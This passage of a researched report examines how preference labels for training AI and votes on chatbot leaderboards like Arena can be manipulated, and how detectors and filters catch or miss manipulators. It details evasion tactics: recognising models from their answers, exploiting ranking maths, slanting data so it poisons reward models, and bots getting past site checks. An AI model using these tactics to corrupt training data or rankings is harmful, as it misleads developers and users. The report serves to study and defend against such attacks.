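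Manipulators with a narrow target can label all other comparisons honestly. If the target appears in 5% of comparisons and they always agree with each other on those, their overall agreement rises only from 63% to about 65%. To detect this, an employer would have to guess the target and examine those comparisons separately.

Shared errors are better evidence of coordination than general agreement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples of summary comparisons that 22 people judged. One split 11 to 11, and the other was unanimous. Agreement on the first is weak evidence, but two annotators who both pick the summary that all 22 people rejected in the second deserve a closer look. If 5% of honest people would make that choice, two of them choosing independently would both make it once in 400 times.

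Matching devices or working hours can strengthen the case, but colleagues in one office may share both for innocent reasons.

### Paying for more than one label

RDMA and similar scores can't work with one label per comparison, because there is no average to deviate from. An employer can create an average by giving the same comparison to several people. MultiPref has four judgements for each pair and HelpSteer2, another public dataset, has three to five, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

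Besides helping with detection, overlapping assignments let developers train a reward model on how raters' opinions split instead of on a single verdict, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does. However, they reduce coverage, because a budget of 300,000 labels covers 300,000 comparisons with one label each, but only 100,000 with three.

A majority vote among three people offers limited protection. In the Ramaphosa example, where 73% of honest people prefer his answer, it wins about 82% of majority votes when all three annotators are honest. If one of the three is a manipulator, it wins 53%, and if two are, it always loses.

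Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, make the same point about two colluders among three workers. They also warn against estimating each worker's reliability from agreement with others. In their simulations, a model that assumed independent workers tended to misidentify colluders as experts because the colluders agreed so often.

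Rules for combining labels can also give manipulators openings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) kept the three most similar judgements of each comparison to limit the influence of outliers. If three of five annotators colluded, that rule could discard the two honest judgements. The paper also dropped the 22% of comparisons whose combined score was neutral because annotators disagreed. One mild vote against two mild honest ones is enough to get a comparison dropped. These weaknesses follow from the rules, and nobody has shown that manipulators exploited them.

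Even when each comparison gets several labels, two annotators may have labeled few of the same comparisons. If a queue randomly assigns 100,000 comparisons to three annotators each from a pool of 1,000, each person gives 300 labels, but two people share only 0.6 comparisons on average. That is enough data to compare each annotator with the rest of the pool, but far too little to spot copying between two of them. Song and colleagues have to leave out pairs of workers with no tasks in common.

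The employer could give the same 40 comparisons to every annotator, which would add 40,000 labels, or 13%. But a common set makes it easier for annotators to coordinate their answers. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends giving each task to at least two workers, randomising assignments, and shuffling the identifiers of tasks and workers, so that workers can't easily agree to cheat on particular tasks. Scattering the 40 comparisons among ordinary work would preserve some of that protection.

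A cheaper way to check individual annotators is to collect three labels for a random tenth of comparisons and one for each of the rest. This takes 20% more labels than labeling every comparison once, and about a quarter of each annotator's labels can then be compared with someone else's.

### Hidden checks and missing records

Employers can also hide test questions in the queue, but most preference comparisons have no correct answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that, on three of four datasets, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reliably tell careful work from careless work. They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether their choices match.

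Checking raters for consistency suits carelessness modelled as random clicking, but someone who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

A check for slanted labels could change the property that annotators are suspected of favouring and keep the rest of the comparison as similar as possible. *JudgmentBench* did this for research, asking annotators to judge earlier pairs again after they had been rewritten so that the weaker answer was the longer one. Annotators who judge by length should switch to the weaker answer, and those who judge by quality should not. One switch proves little, because rewriting an answer can also change its quality. The employer also has to suspect length before running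 this test. Manipulators may learn to recognise the tests, a risk that *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) raises for sybil workers.

All of these methods need records that may not reach the developer. A company that buys a finished dataset may receive the answers and the winning choices without annotator codes, times or assignment logs. It can still check whether answers with certain properties win unusually often, but it can't tell whether twenty people or one agency produced the pattern. The agency may have those records, but if it organised the manipulation, its contracts and identity checks offer the developer no protection.

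## Tests on votes from public chatbot comparison sites

Arena records which models wrote each pair of answers and can group votes by network address. The buyer of a finished dataset often lacks this information. Several teams have used Arena's past votes to test ways of finding manipulators. Most of them planted the false votes themselves, while the site's builders tested their detector on careless users, not dishonest ones.

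### How the site gets its votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site its authors built, Arena, where visitors can keep chatting with two anonymous models until they prefer one. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if visitors cast them before seeing the models' names. The site also filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker. These rules should stop people from voting for a favourite, but only if they can't recognise a model from its answers.

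Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers also use votes from such sites to train and test reward models. Even honest votes are noisy. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to recheck 160 comparisons, looking up facts and spending three to five minutes on each. The visitors' votes matched the students' choices 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the models. The students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. A detector that flagged every vote that differed from a student's choice would flag 17% to 27% of these ordinary votes.

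### Adding up surprising votes

The builders' detector compares each of a user's votes with past votes on the same two models. It works in four steps:

1. Record a vote as 1 if the user prefers the second model in the pair and 0 if the user prefers the first. The order comes from the site's records, so it has nothing to do with which answer appears on the left.
2. Give the new vote $H'$ a p-value, which is the share of votes on that pair that are at least as high, counting the new one. With $n$ past votes $h$,

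$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{h \ge H'\}}{n+1}.$$

3. After the user's $j$-th vote, combine the p-values with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\log p_i.$$

4. At five randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes, compare $M_j$ with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution, and flag the user if

$$M_j \ge \chi^2_{2j,\,1-\alpha/5}.$$

Suppose a pair has 99 past votes, 19 of them for the second model. A new vote for that model gets a p-value of (1 + 19)/100, or 0.2. The smaller the p-value, the more it adds to $M$.

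The significance level $\alpha$ is roughly the share of honest users that the site is willing to flag by mistake. A form of the Bonferroni correction divides it among the five checks, so at a level of 0.1, each check uses a threshold that an honest user should reach no more than 2% of the time. The following table shows what happens to a user whose votes all have a p-value of 0.2:

| Votes cast | $M$ | Threshold | Flagged if checked |
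|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.2 | 35.0 | No |
| 14 | 45.1 | 45.4 | No |
| 15 | 48.3 | 48.0 | Yes |
| 20 | 64.4 | 60.4 | Yes |

No single vote here is unusual, since a fifth of past voters made the same choice. The method flags the user for making such a choice every time. It can miss milder bias. If every vote had a p-value of 0.3, $M$ would reach only 241 after 100 votes, below the threshold of 243.

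The random timing stops manipulators from planning around the checks, but many users never reach one. If the checks are equally likely to fall at any position from 1 to 100, about 58% of people who cast ten votes and 86% of those who cast three will miss all five. A group that casts only a few votes from each of many addresses would mostly go unchecked.

The published formula also misses about half of all surprising votes. A vote for the first model counts as 0, and every past vote is at least 0, so its p-value is always 1 and it adds nothing to $M$, even if 98 of 99 past voters preferred the second model. For the same reason, honest users add at most about 0.74 per vote on average, while the threshold allows for about 2. This keeps false alarms rare but makes manipulators much harder to catch. Scoring surprise in both directions would fix the problem, and the software Arena runs may already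 do so.

### Fifty users, half of them abnormal

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 users. They picked 25 by hand because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent 100 times. The other 25 were a random sample of users with at least 50 votes, whose prompts the team read to make sure they looked normal. At a significance level of 0.1, the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
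|---|---|---|
| Abnormal users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The method flagged 14 users, 13 of whom were abnormal, a precision of 93%. But it missed 12 of the 25 abnormal users, so its recall was 52%. The false positive rate was 4%.

The paper says the method has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%. At this level, those figures match the share of flagged users who were abnormal (13 of 14) and the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36). By the usual definitions, the true positive rate is 52% and the true negative rate is 96%. The paper's wording suggests that the method catches nine in ten abnormal users, but it caught about half.

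The high precision also depends on half the sample being abnormal. If 20 of every 1,000 users were abnormal, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct flags and 39 wrong ones, a precision of 21%. This estimate is rough because it relies on one false alarm among 25 normal users, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 20%.

The team also tried a looser level of 0.3. This lowers the threshold for ten votes from 35 to about 31, so the user in the earlier example would be flagged after ten votes. A lower threshold catches more abnormal users but also flags more normal ones.

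A larger test of this kind would still provide little evidence about coordinated manipulation. The team chose the abnormal users because their prompts were odd, and nothing suggests that any of these users wanted to promote a model or worked with anyone else. The users the method missed behaved abnormally only some of the time, as a careful manipulator would. Chiang and colleagues tried more rigorous versions of the test, but these weren't sensitive enough.

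Other sites have adopted the method anyway. SciArena, where visitors compare answers to questions about scientific literature, counts public votes only from users who pass the same test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the site in *SciArena* but report no detection rates for the test. They checked a random sample of 133 public votes by hand and judged 12 (9%) to be wrong. These could be honest mistakes, and a sample of single votes can't show whether several users were working together.

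### The cost of moving a model

Secret voting for a favourite requires recognising it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested, using little more than the words it contained. Several of the paper's authors also helped to build Chatbot Arena. The team then added hostile votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past ones and counted how many it took to change the ranking:

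| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models with many votes were harder to move in the rankings. GPT-4o had 77,509 votes, and pushing it from third place to fourth took 3,125 hostile votes, although the paper's summary gives a figure of under 1,000 for any move of one place.

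The manipulators in this simulation voted only when they thought they had recognised their target. With 129 models on the site, any one of them appears in about one conversation in 65, so manipulators abandon most of the conversations they start. The abandoned conversations provide evidence that the votes don't, and somebody who opens 65 conversations for every vote should be easier to notice than somebody who casts a few odd votes.

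The paper estimates the cost of an attack as

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number the site allows per account, and the three costs are for one account, one action and the software that recognises the target. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free. The total is then about the cost of the software, which the team puts at $440.

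Each defence raises a different part of the attacker's costs. If a site allows 100 conversations per account and a fake account costs a dollar, moving a model from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts and add only about $2,000. Rejecting prompts that have appeared before looks much more effective. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing the software for a new prompt costs $2.20, or about $453,000 for 206,000 conversations.

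That estimate is probably too high, because researchers later identified models from answers to prompts that were not in their classifiers' training data. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, collected answers from three models through Arena itself. On sets of 30 new prompts, their classifier identified the right model 22 to 30 times. When Fleisig and colleagues identified a model with public weights, they were right more than 80% of the time, but they did much worse with models available only through a company's servers.

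Limits on accounts also affect honest visitors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the number of actions taken by the median honest user, but by definition up to half of honest users would want to do more. Requiring logins raises the cost of each account and adds little work for people who already have an email address, but the team warns that people may vote differently when they are not anonymous.

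### Which pattern fits the votes better

The same paper proposes two statistical tests that compare a user's whole record with a model of how people vote. The first needs only a description of honest voting, which a site can estimate from past data. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are a user's votes, the score is

$$T(x) = -2\ln\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i \mid \text{honest}).$$

The site then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and calculates their scores. It flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users score at least as high.

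This test detected manipulators who backed their target and clicked at random on everything else. It failed against those who followed the public leaderboard whenever their target was absent, because most of their votes then matched those of honest users. No test can separate manipulators from honest users if both groups' votes follow exactly the same pattern.

The second test tries to spoil the imitation by publishing a slightly wrong leaderboard. The site adds random noise to the published scores, so anyone who copies them also copies the errors. It can then calculate which explanation fits a user's votes better:

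$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{copied the altered leaderboard})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{honest})}.$$

Suppose honest people prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, but the altered scores imply 40%. Over 50 comparisons like this, someone copying the altered scores would pick A about 20 times, and an honest person about 35 times. With 20 votes for A, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{20}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{30} \approx 15{,}000,$$

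which strongly favours copying. With 35 votes for A it is about 1 in 10,000, which favours honesty just as strongly.

In the team's simulations, more noise made manipulators easier to catch but moved models further from their true ranks. In the example above, every reader would see the worse model ranked above the better one, which is a serious drawback for a site meant to publish an accurate ranking.

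It also conflicts with publishing the votes. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced by a newer version, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025 so that anyone could reproduce it. Manipulators could have used the same data to work out the true scores.

Both tests look for bias towards particular models. Someone who wanted to change a reward model might instead favour a claim or style that appears in many models' answers. Their choice of models could then look ordinary, even if every vote was slanted.

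### Three filters against planted votes

Min and colleagues used the same 1.7 million votes to test defences against a more efficient attack. A Bradley–Terry ranking calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote can affect a model that wasn't in the comparison. If a model often beats B, for example, a new win for B also raises that model's score. Manipulators can therefore use almost every comparison they see, not just the one in 65 that includes their target. With 20,000 hostile votes, this attack raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when manipulators voted only on comparisons that included their target.

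Honest votes did little to dilute the effect. When the team added 100,000 of them, the attack lost at most about one place.

The first defence suspended any user who gave the same response many times in a row and discarded their next 200 votes. In the simpler attack, manipulators abstain whenever their target is missing. The defence removed 80% of the gain from this attack, even when the site waited for 100 identical responses before acting. However, manipulators could avoid suspension by varying their responses, and a suspension does little harm to a group with plenty of spare accounts.

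The second was the likelihood test from Huang, Nasr and colleagues. It initially detected one version of the more efficient attack. When manipulators cast about 20% of their votes as ordinary users would, the detection rate fell to 20%, but their gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. Another version was hard to detect even without this change.

The third defence discarded votes with improbable results, regardless of who had cast them. If past scores gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning and the other one won, the filter discarded the vote. At this setting, the two strongest versions of the attack still gained six and seven places. At the loosest setting, which discarded a vote only if the winner's chance had been below 10%, they gained ten and nine places.

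The filter would also distort honest votes, which the change in the target's rank doesn't measure. Suppose honest people prefer model A to model B 75% of the time. The filter keeps every vote for A and discards every vote for B, so 100 honest votes become 75 wins for A and no losses. Because the filter favours the existing ranking, new votes could never correct past scores that overrated A, even if an earlier attack had caused the error.

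### Bad votes and odd votes

Uncoordinated votes can also disturb a ranking. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in their copy of about 55,000 with random choices. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. When hostile voters instead supplied 10% of the votes and always backed their target, Mistral-7b-instruct rose to 29th and Llama-2-7b-chat to 17th.

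These three models were easy to move in the rankings because together they appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. Careless voters moved two of them about as far as an attack might, so a sudden change in rank is poor evidence of manipulation.

Looking for voters who disagree with others may not help much either. Zhao and colleagues note that the four committed students described in the first section rarely agreed about open-ended answers, and warn that manipulators could escape notice by voting on questions that already divide honest people.

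Agreement can also be high. On SciArena's questions, a second expert from a closely related field made the same choice as the first in 82% of 400 comparisons. Experts who judged the same comparisons again at least two weeks later repeated their original choices 94% of the time. A detector based on disagreement is therefore likely to work better on specialist questions with qualified voters than on an open site where people ask about anything.

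The top of a ranking can depend on even fewer votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. (The first author, Jenny Huang, is not the Huang from the study on attack costs.) The researchers first estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly.

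Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The paper contradicts itself on which model led before the removal, and The Decoder reported that the two losses belonged to the other top model, GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have risen from second place to first.

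The result doesn't mean that two hostile votes can put any model at the top. The leading two models had almost equal scores, and the team searched for the most damaging pair of votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Other rankings were sturdier:

| Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
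| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Unlike the others, MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this explains much of its stability.

The method finds influential votes but doesn't show whether anyone cast them dishonestly. A language model used as a judge rated both Arena votes as unusual, but the voters may have misclicked or had their own reasons. A site could use the method to decide which votes to inspect first, since checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

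The result also shows how a detector's mistakes could change a ranking. A filter that discards improbable results would probably have removed both of these defeats, because GPT-4 should beat models ranked that far below it. If the votes were honest, the filter alone could have changed which model ranked first.

### Changing the ranking with sincere votes

People can manipulate the results without casting false votes, by choosing their prompts. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and then vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues studied this with more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They simulated it by adding copies of real votes from whichever language suited each model best.

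They also added copies of other models to the ranking, choosing models that the target usually beat but its rivals beat less often. Adding ten copies raised most targets by one to seven places, and one target rose from 19th to 4th. Ordinary strategic voting raised models by up to 20 places, and moving a model two or three places usually took less than 2% of all votes. Combining the methods could raise a model by up to 45 places.

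A test for unusual votes can detect little when a model's supporters influence its ranking only through the prompts they choose, because each vote may be exactly what an honest expert would choose given the two answers. A rise in the share of prompts from one language or subject is better evidence, especially if a few accounts write most of those prompts. Like the rating spikes on shopping sites, this rise could have an innocent cause, such as a new group of users discovering the site.

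Fleisig and colleagues point out that reusing these prompts to test new models will favour models similar to the one the manipulators supported.

In April 2025, a dispute arose over another way to influence a ranking without false votes. Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customised to appeal to human voters. Even a perfect detector of false votes would not have flagged this, because the complaint was about the model rather than the voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's response, which faulted Meta for not making the customisation clearer and promised to update the leaderboard rules. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review.

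### What Arena says it does

Zhao and colleagues report that by late 2024 Arena was using the test for unusual users, two commercial bot-blocking services, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and filters for low-quality and very common prompts. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) adds that the site monitors patterns in prompts for signs of coordinated voting. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the operators on further protections, including logins.

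The bot checks were not enough on their own to prevent automated voting. In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site. The program got past both services and voted, choosing only "tie" to avoid distorting the ranking. About a fifth of the answers came from a family of models that its developer released two days later, which suggests that the site was showing unreleased models unusually often to gather votes on them.

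A few hostile votes also matter most for new models. Arena (2026), in a policy last updated on 30 April, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. If a model has won half of 1,000 comparisons against equally strong opponents, 100 hostile votes in its favour raise its win rate to 54.5%, whereas the same 100 votes raise it to only 50.1% if it has won half of 50,000.

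The 2026 policy explains in detail how models enter the ranking and how often they appear, but neither it nor the previous version (LMArena, September 2025) describes any checks for false votes. The older policy did name sybil attacks as a concern, and it promised statistical defences and optional logins. Arena may still use such defences without describing them, since manipulators could stay below any threshold it published. Its *FAQ* now invites visitors to vote as often as they like, which is hard to reconcile with the daily limit from 2024 unless few people reach it.

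Outsiders can't judge how well the current defences work without details or results. In a note included in the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. That is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the only published evaluation of the site's detector found that it missed nearly half of the users it was supposed to catch, even though they weren't trying to hide.

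## Evidence from paid labelling work

Labelling firms can check identity documents, watch screens and dismiss people, while Arena has little control over its anonymous visitors. Reports still describe a lot of cheating at these firms, mostly to earn money or save effort. Some cheaters worked in organised groups, and one contractor admitted trying to damage the models. None of these reports describes a group that slanted preference labels to steer a model.

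### What contractors and account sellers have done

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents about projects for OpenAI. These projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost the work for using AI to do it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter. The people who used AI were apparently individuals taking a shortcut.

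A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, described sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst one, to sabotage training. First-hand accounts of hostile labelling are rare, but this one is anonymous and uncorroborated. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the same person doubting that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. In the first section's example, one rater in 500 who always chose the Zuma answer would lower the share preferring Ramaphosa only from 73% to 72.9%, which supports that doubt.

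Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation of a project that Scale AI, a large labelling company, ran for Google. According to the investigation, which covered March 2023 to April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by chatbots. Some whom the company had caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before anything reached customers.

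A former manager on the project recalled 800 spammers arriving in one team at once. Scale AI's own staff had assigned them there, so their arriving together is not evidence of a coordinated attack. A detector that looked for groups of bad accounts would have found this group, but that would not have shown that its members had ever been in contact.

The trade in accounts is organised. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as account buyers and owners on Facebook and WhatsApp. Most of the accounts on offer were for Outlier, a Scale AI platform that pays much more in rich countries than in poor ones. Workers in Kenya told the reporters that they used accounts registered in Canada or Italy, and one said he split the pay equally with the owner. Another man managed a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Some sellers were swindlers, and one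 took $100 from the reporters without handing over an account.

Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a *Business Insider* investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to such accounts, real or fake. The number of accounts in use is unknown.

| Case | Coordinated? | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors using AI on OpenAI projects | No sign of it | Saving effort |
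| Contractor choosing the worst answers | No, one person | Damaging the models |
| Spam on Scale AI's Google project | Unclear | Pay |
| Sale and rental of Outlier accounts | Yes | Pay |

People who rent an account have a reason to label carefully, because poor work can get the account suspended. But anyone who controls 40 accounts could slant the labels from all of them. If each account supplied 300 labels to a dataset of 300,000, that would be 12,000 labels, or 4%. In several of the planted-label experiments, manipulation worked with a smaller share, although the manipulators could usually choose which comparisons to alter.

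### AI use that looks like collusion

The guidelines that Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use AI detectors, calling them unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge a contractor's overall pattern of work, looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion. They may not tell contractors the reasons for their suspicion, since that would teach people what to hide. Withholding the reasons also makes a mistaken accusation harder to rebut. Landymore reports that Scale AI had earlier advised supervisors to run entries through a detector called ZeroGPT. Neither account gives an error rate for its method.

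Most of those clues are in written work, such as an explanation of a choice. A bare preference label has no text, so the only clues left are the speed and pattern of choices. Even written clues are easy to remove. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises *New Scientist* interviews in which one AI trainer said that only the most careless get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another trainer, promoted to catching colleagues, relied on software that took screenshots at random moments, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab. Screenshots can also expose AI use behind a bare label, but not if the contractor uses a chatbot on their phone.

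Undetected AI use could also trigger false alarms for coordination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 annotators separately ask the same chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice, which is always the same for a given comparison. Any two of them will agree on every comparison they share, while Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed on only 63%. The 200 annotators form 19,900 matching pairs, which a collusion detector would report as large-scale coordination.

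A developer would have good reason to discard the labels in this example, because a fifth of the dataset would reflect one chatbot's preferences, but accusing the annotators of working together would be a mistake.

### What routine checks catch

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions with known answers | Random clicking, crude bots | People who slant only some subjects |
| Agreement with other annotators | Random answers | Colluders, people who always give the commonest answer |
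| Response time | Choices made without reading | Bots that wait |
| Device and location | Several accounts on one machine, known VPNs | Rented accounts on separate home connections |

Hidden questions with known answers, often called gold questions, work best when the answer is obvious. Suppose careful annotators get 90% of them right, and the employer requires at least eight correct answers out of ten. About 93% of careful annotators will pass, and so will about 5% of people who click at random between two answers. A manipulator who cares only about one brand or claim can answer the gold questions honestly and pass as often as a careful annotator.

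Response times can be strong evidence in extreme cases. Two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a labeller who chooses between them after ten seconds has probably not read them. But employers can make honest labellers hurry. Bianet describes a project where the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A threshold based on the earlier, slower work could have flagged much of the team.

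Location checks have a similar weakness. Outlier asks for a photo ID and a local phone number and looks for commercial VPNs, but the people renting accounts told AlgorithmWatch that they got around these checks with residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. The team manager with 40 blocked accounts was sure his proxies had not given him away, but he did not know what had. Outlier says it also uses behavioural signals. The manager's confusion suggests that a secret check may stay effective longer than a widely known one, though nobody outside the company can tell whether all 40 accounts deserved blocking.

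Scale AI also told staff to turn away contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. Such a ban excludes honest workers in those countries and doesn't catch a Kenyan worker who uses a Canadian account.

Closer monitoring also creates privacy risks. According to Bianet, a security breach involving the labelling firm Mercor exposed facial biometrics, recorded job interviews and screenshots of contractors' computers, and led to several lawsuits in April 2026.

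AI agents have made attention checks, the questions surveys use to confirm that a person is reading, less reliable. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answered surveys as an invented person and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which included logic puzzles and questions meant to be harder for people than for machines.

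A check meant to screen out agents makes the problem slightly worse if agents pass it more often than people do. For example, if agents run 100 of 1,000 accounts and 95% of real people pass, the check removes 45 people and almost no agents, so the agents' share rises from 10% to about 10.5%. Labelling firms are better protected than most surveys because they can ask for documents and watch workers' screens. But an identity check only shows who opened an account, and that person can still have an agent do the labelling.

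### Estimating error rates without an answer key

An employer who has several labels for each item can estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts by treating the majority's answers as true and counting how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then recalculates the likely answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

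Let $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ be the probability that annotator $j$ records answer $l$ when the true answer is $k$, and let $p_k$ be the share of items whose true answer is $k$. If $m$ annotators record the answers $l_1,\dots,l_m$ for an item, then

$$P(\text{true answer is } k \mid l_1,\dots,l_m) \;\propto\; p_k\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_j}.$$

Suppose Ines is wrong 10% of the time, while Jon and Kim are each wrong 40% of the time. Ines chooses answer A, and the other two choose B. If A and B are equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A are

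$$\frac{0.9\times 0.4\times 0.4}{0.1\times 0.6\times 0.6} = 4.$$

The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being right, although it lost the vote by two to one.

The method can even use sabotaged labels. If the contractor who admitted choosing the worst answers did so half the time and clicked at random otherwise, they would pick the worse of two answers 75% of the time. Once the method had estimated this rate, it would count each choice of A over B as three-to-one evidence that B is better, whereas purely random clicks would provide no information.

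The method assumes that every question has a right answer, which is often untrue of preferences. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Colluders violate this assumption, which is why the model in Song and colleagues' simulations tended to misclassify them as experts.

### Looking for groups

An employer can look for copiers like those in KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' study by weighting each match by how rare the answer is. If a share $q$ of honest people choose an answer, an independent annotator matches it with probability $q$, while a perfect copier always matches it. A standard measure of the evidence of copying is $\ln(1/q)$. A match on an answer that 95% of people choose adds 0.05, while a match on one that 5% choose adds 3.0, nearly 60 times as much.

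*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) presents a method meant to find hostile workers without assuming anything about how they choose their false answers. The method represents workers and tasks as a network, linking each worker to the tasks they labelled. It uses only contested tasks, where workers gave different answers.

In the simpler version, when workers disagree on a task, each side gets one penalty, split equally among its members. If four people choose A and one chooses B, the four get a quarter of a penalty each and the fifth gets a whole one. The workers with the highest average penalties are the suspects. This fails when colluders outnumber honest workers on a task. If three colluders oppose two honest workers, each colluder gets a third of a penalty and each honest worker gets half.

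A stricter version gives a whole penalty to one person on each side, choosing people so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible. Suppose the same three colluders attack 30 tasks, and on each task they outvote two honest workers who appear on none of the others. The colluders' side gets 30 penalties to split among three people, so each gets ten. The honest side also gets 30 but has 60 people to share them, so the colluders stand out because no honest worker needs more than one.

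On real labelling datasets, removing the workers with the worst reputations made standard methods of combining labels more accurate. Those tasks had correct answers. With preference labels, workers would disagree on far more tasks even without manipulation. If 73% of honest people prefer the Ramaphosa answer, three of them chosen at random will fail to agree unanimously 59% of the time. A small group of manipulators would have to attack many comparisons to be distinguishable from this ordinary disagreement.

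### Spammers and dissenters

Employers who filter out unreliable annotators may remove sincere people with unusual opinions. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues tested how often this happens. They needed every annotator's answers and a record of which annotators were spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered had both. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harm, and 19 of the raters (15%) were known spammers. In the other dataset, 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences with online work, and 40 of the workers (19%) were spammers.

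The team compared three filters. The first calculates each annotator's average Cohen's kappa, which is like Fleiss' kappa but compares two annotators at a time. The second, CrowdTruth, scores annotators on their agreement with one another and with the combined answer, and penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to the Dawid–Skene method. It models each annotator as giving the true answer with some probability and otherwise following a personal spamming habit, such as always answering "no". Each filter removes the lowest-scoring annotators.

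On the Mechanical Turk data, no filter classified people more accurately at any cut-off than removing nobody did. Removing a spammer raises accuracy by as much as removing an honest person lowers it, so at least half of the people removed at each cut-off must have been honest.

The results on DICES-350 were a little better. Using Kappa or MACE to remove annotators worked better than removing nobody, as long as fewer than 10% were removed. The best results came from removing 2–4%, which is only two to five people. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody.

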